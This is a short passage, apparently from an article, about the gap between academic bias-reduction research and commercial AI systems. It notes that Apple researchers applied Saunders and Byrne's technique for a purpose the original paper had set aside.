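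They see this as a gap between universities and industry, since commercial systems still show biases that researchers have reduced in experiments. The count doesn't measure how many companies have adopted the methods anyway. Apple's researchers used Saunders and Byrne's technique four years after its publication, for a purpose the original paper had set aside.
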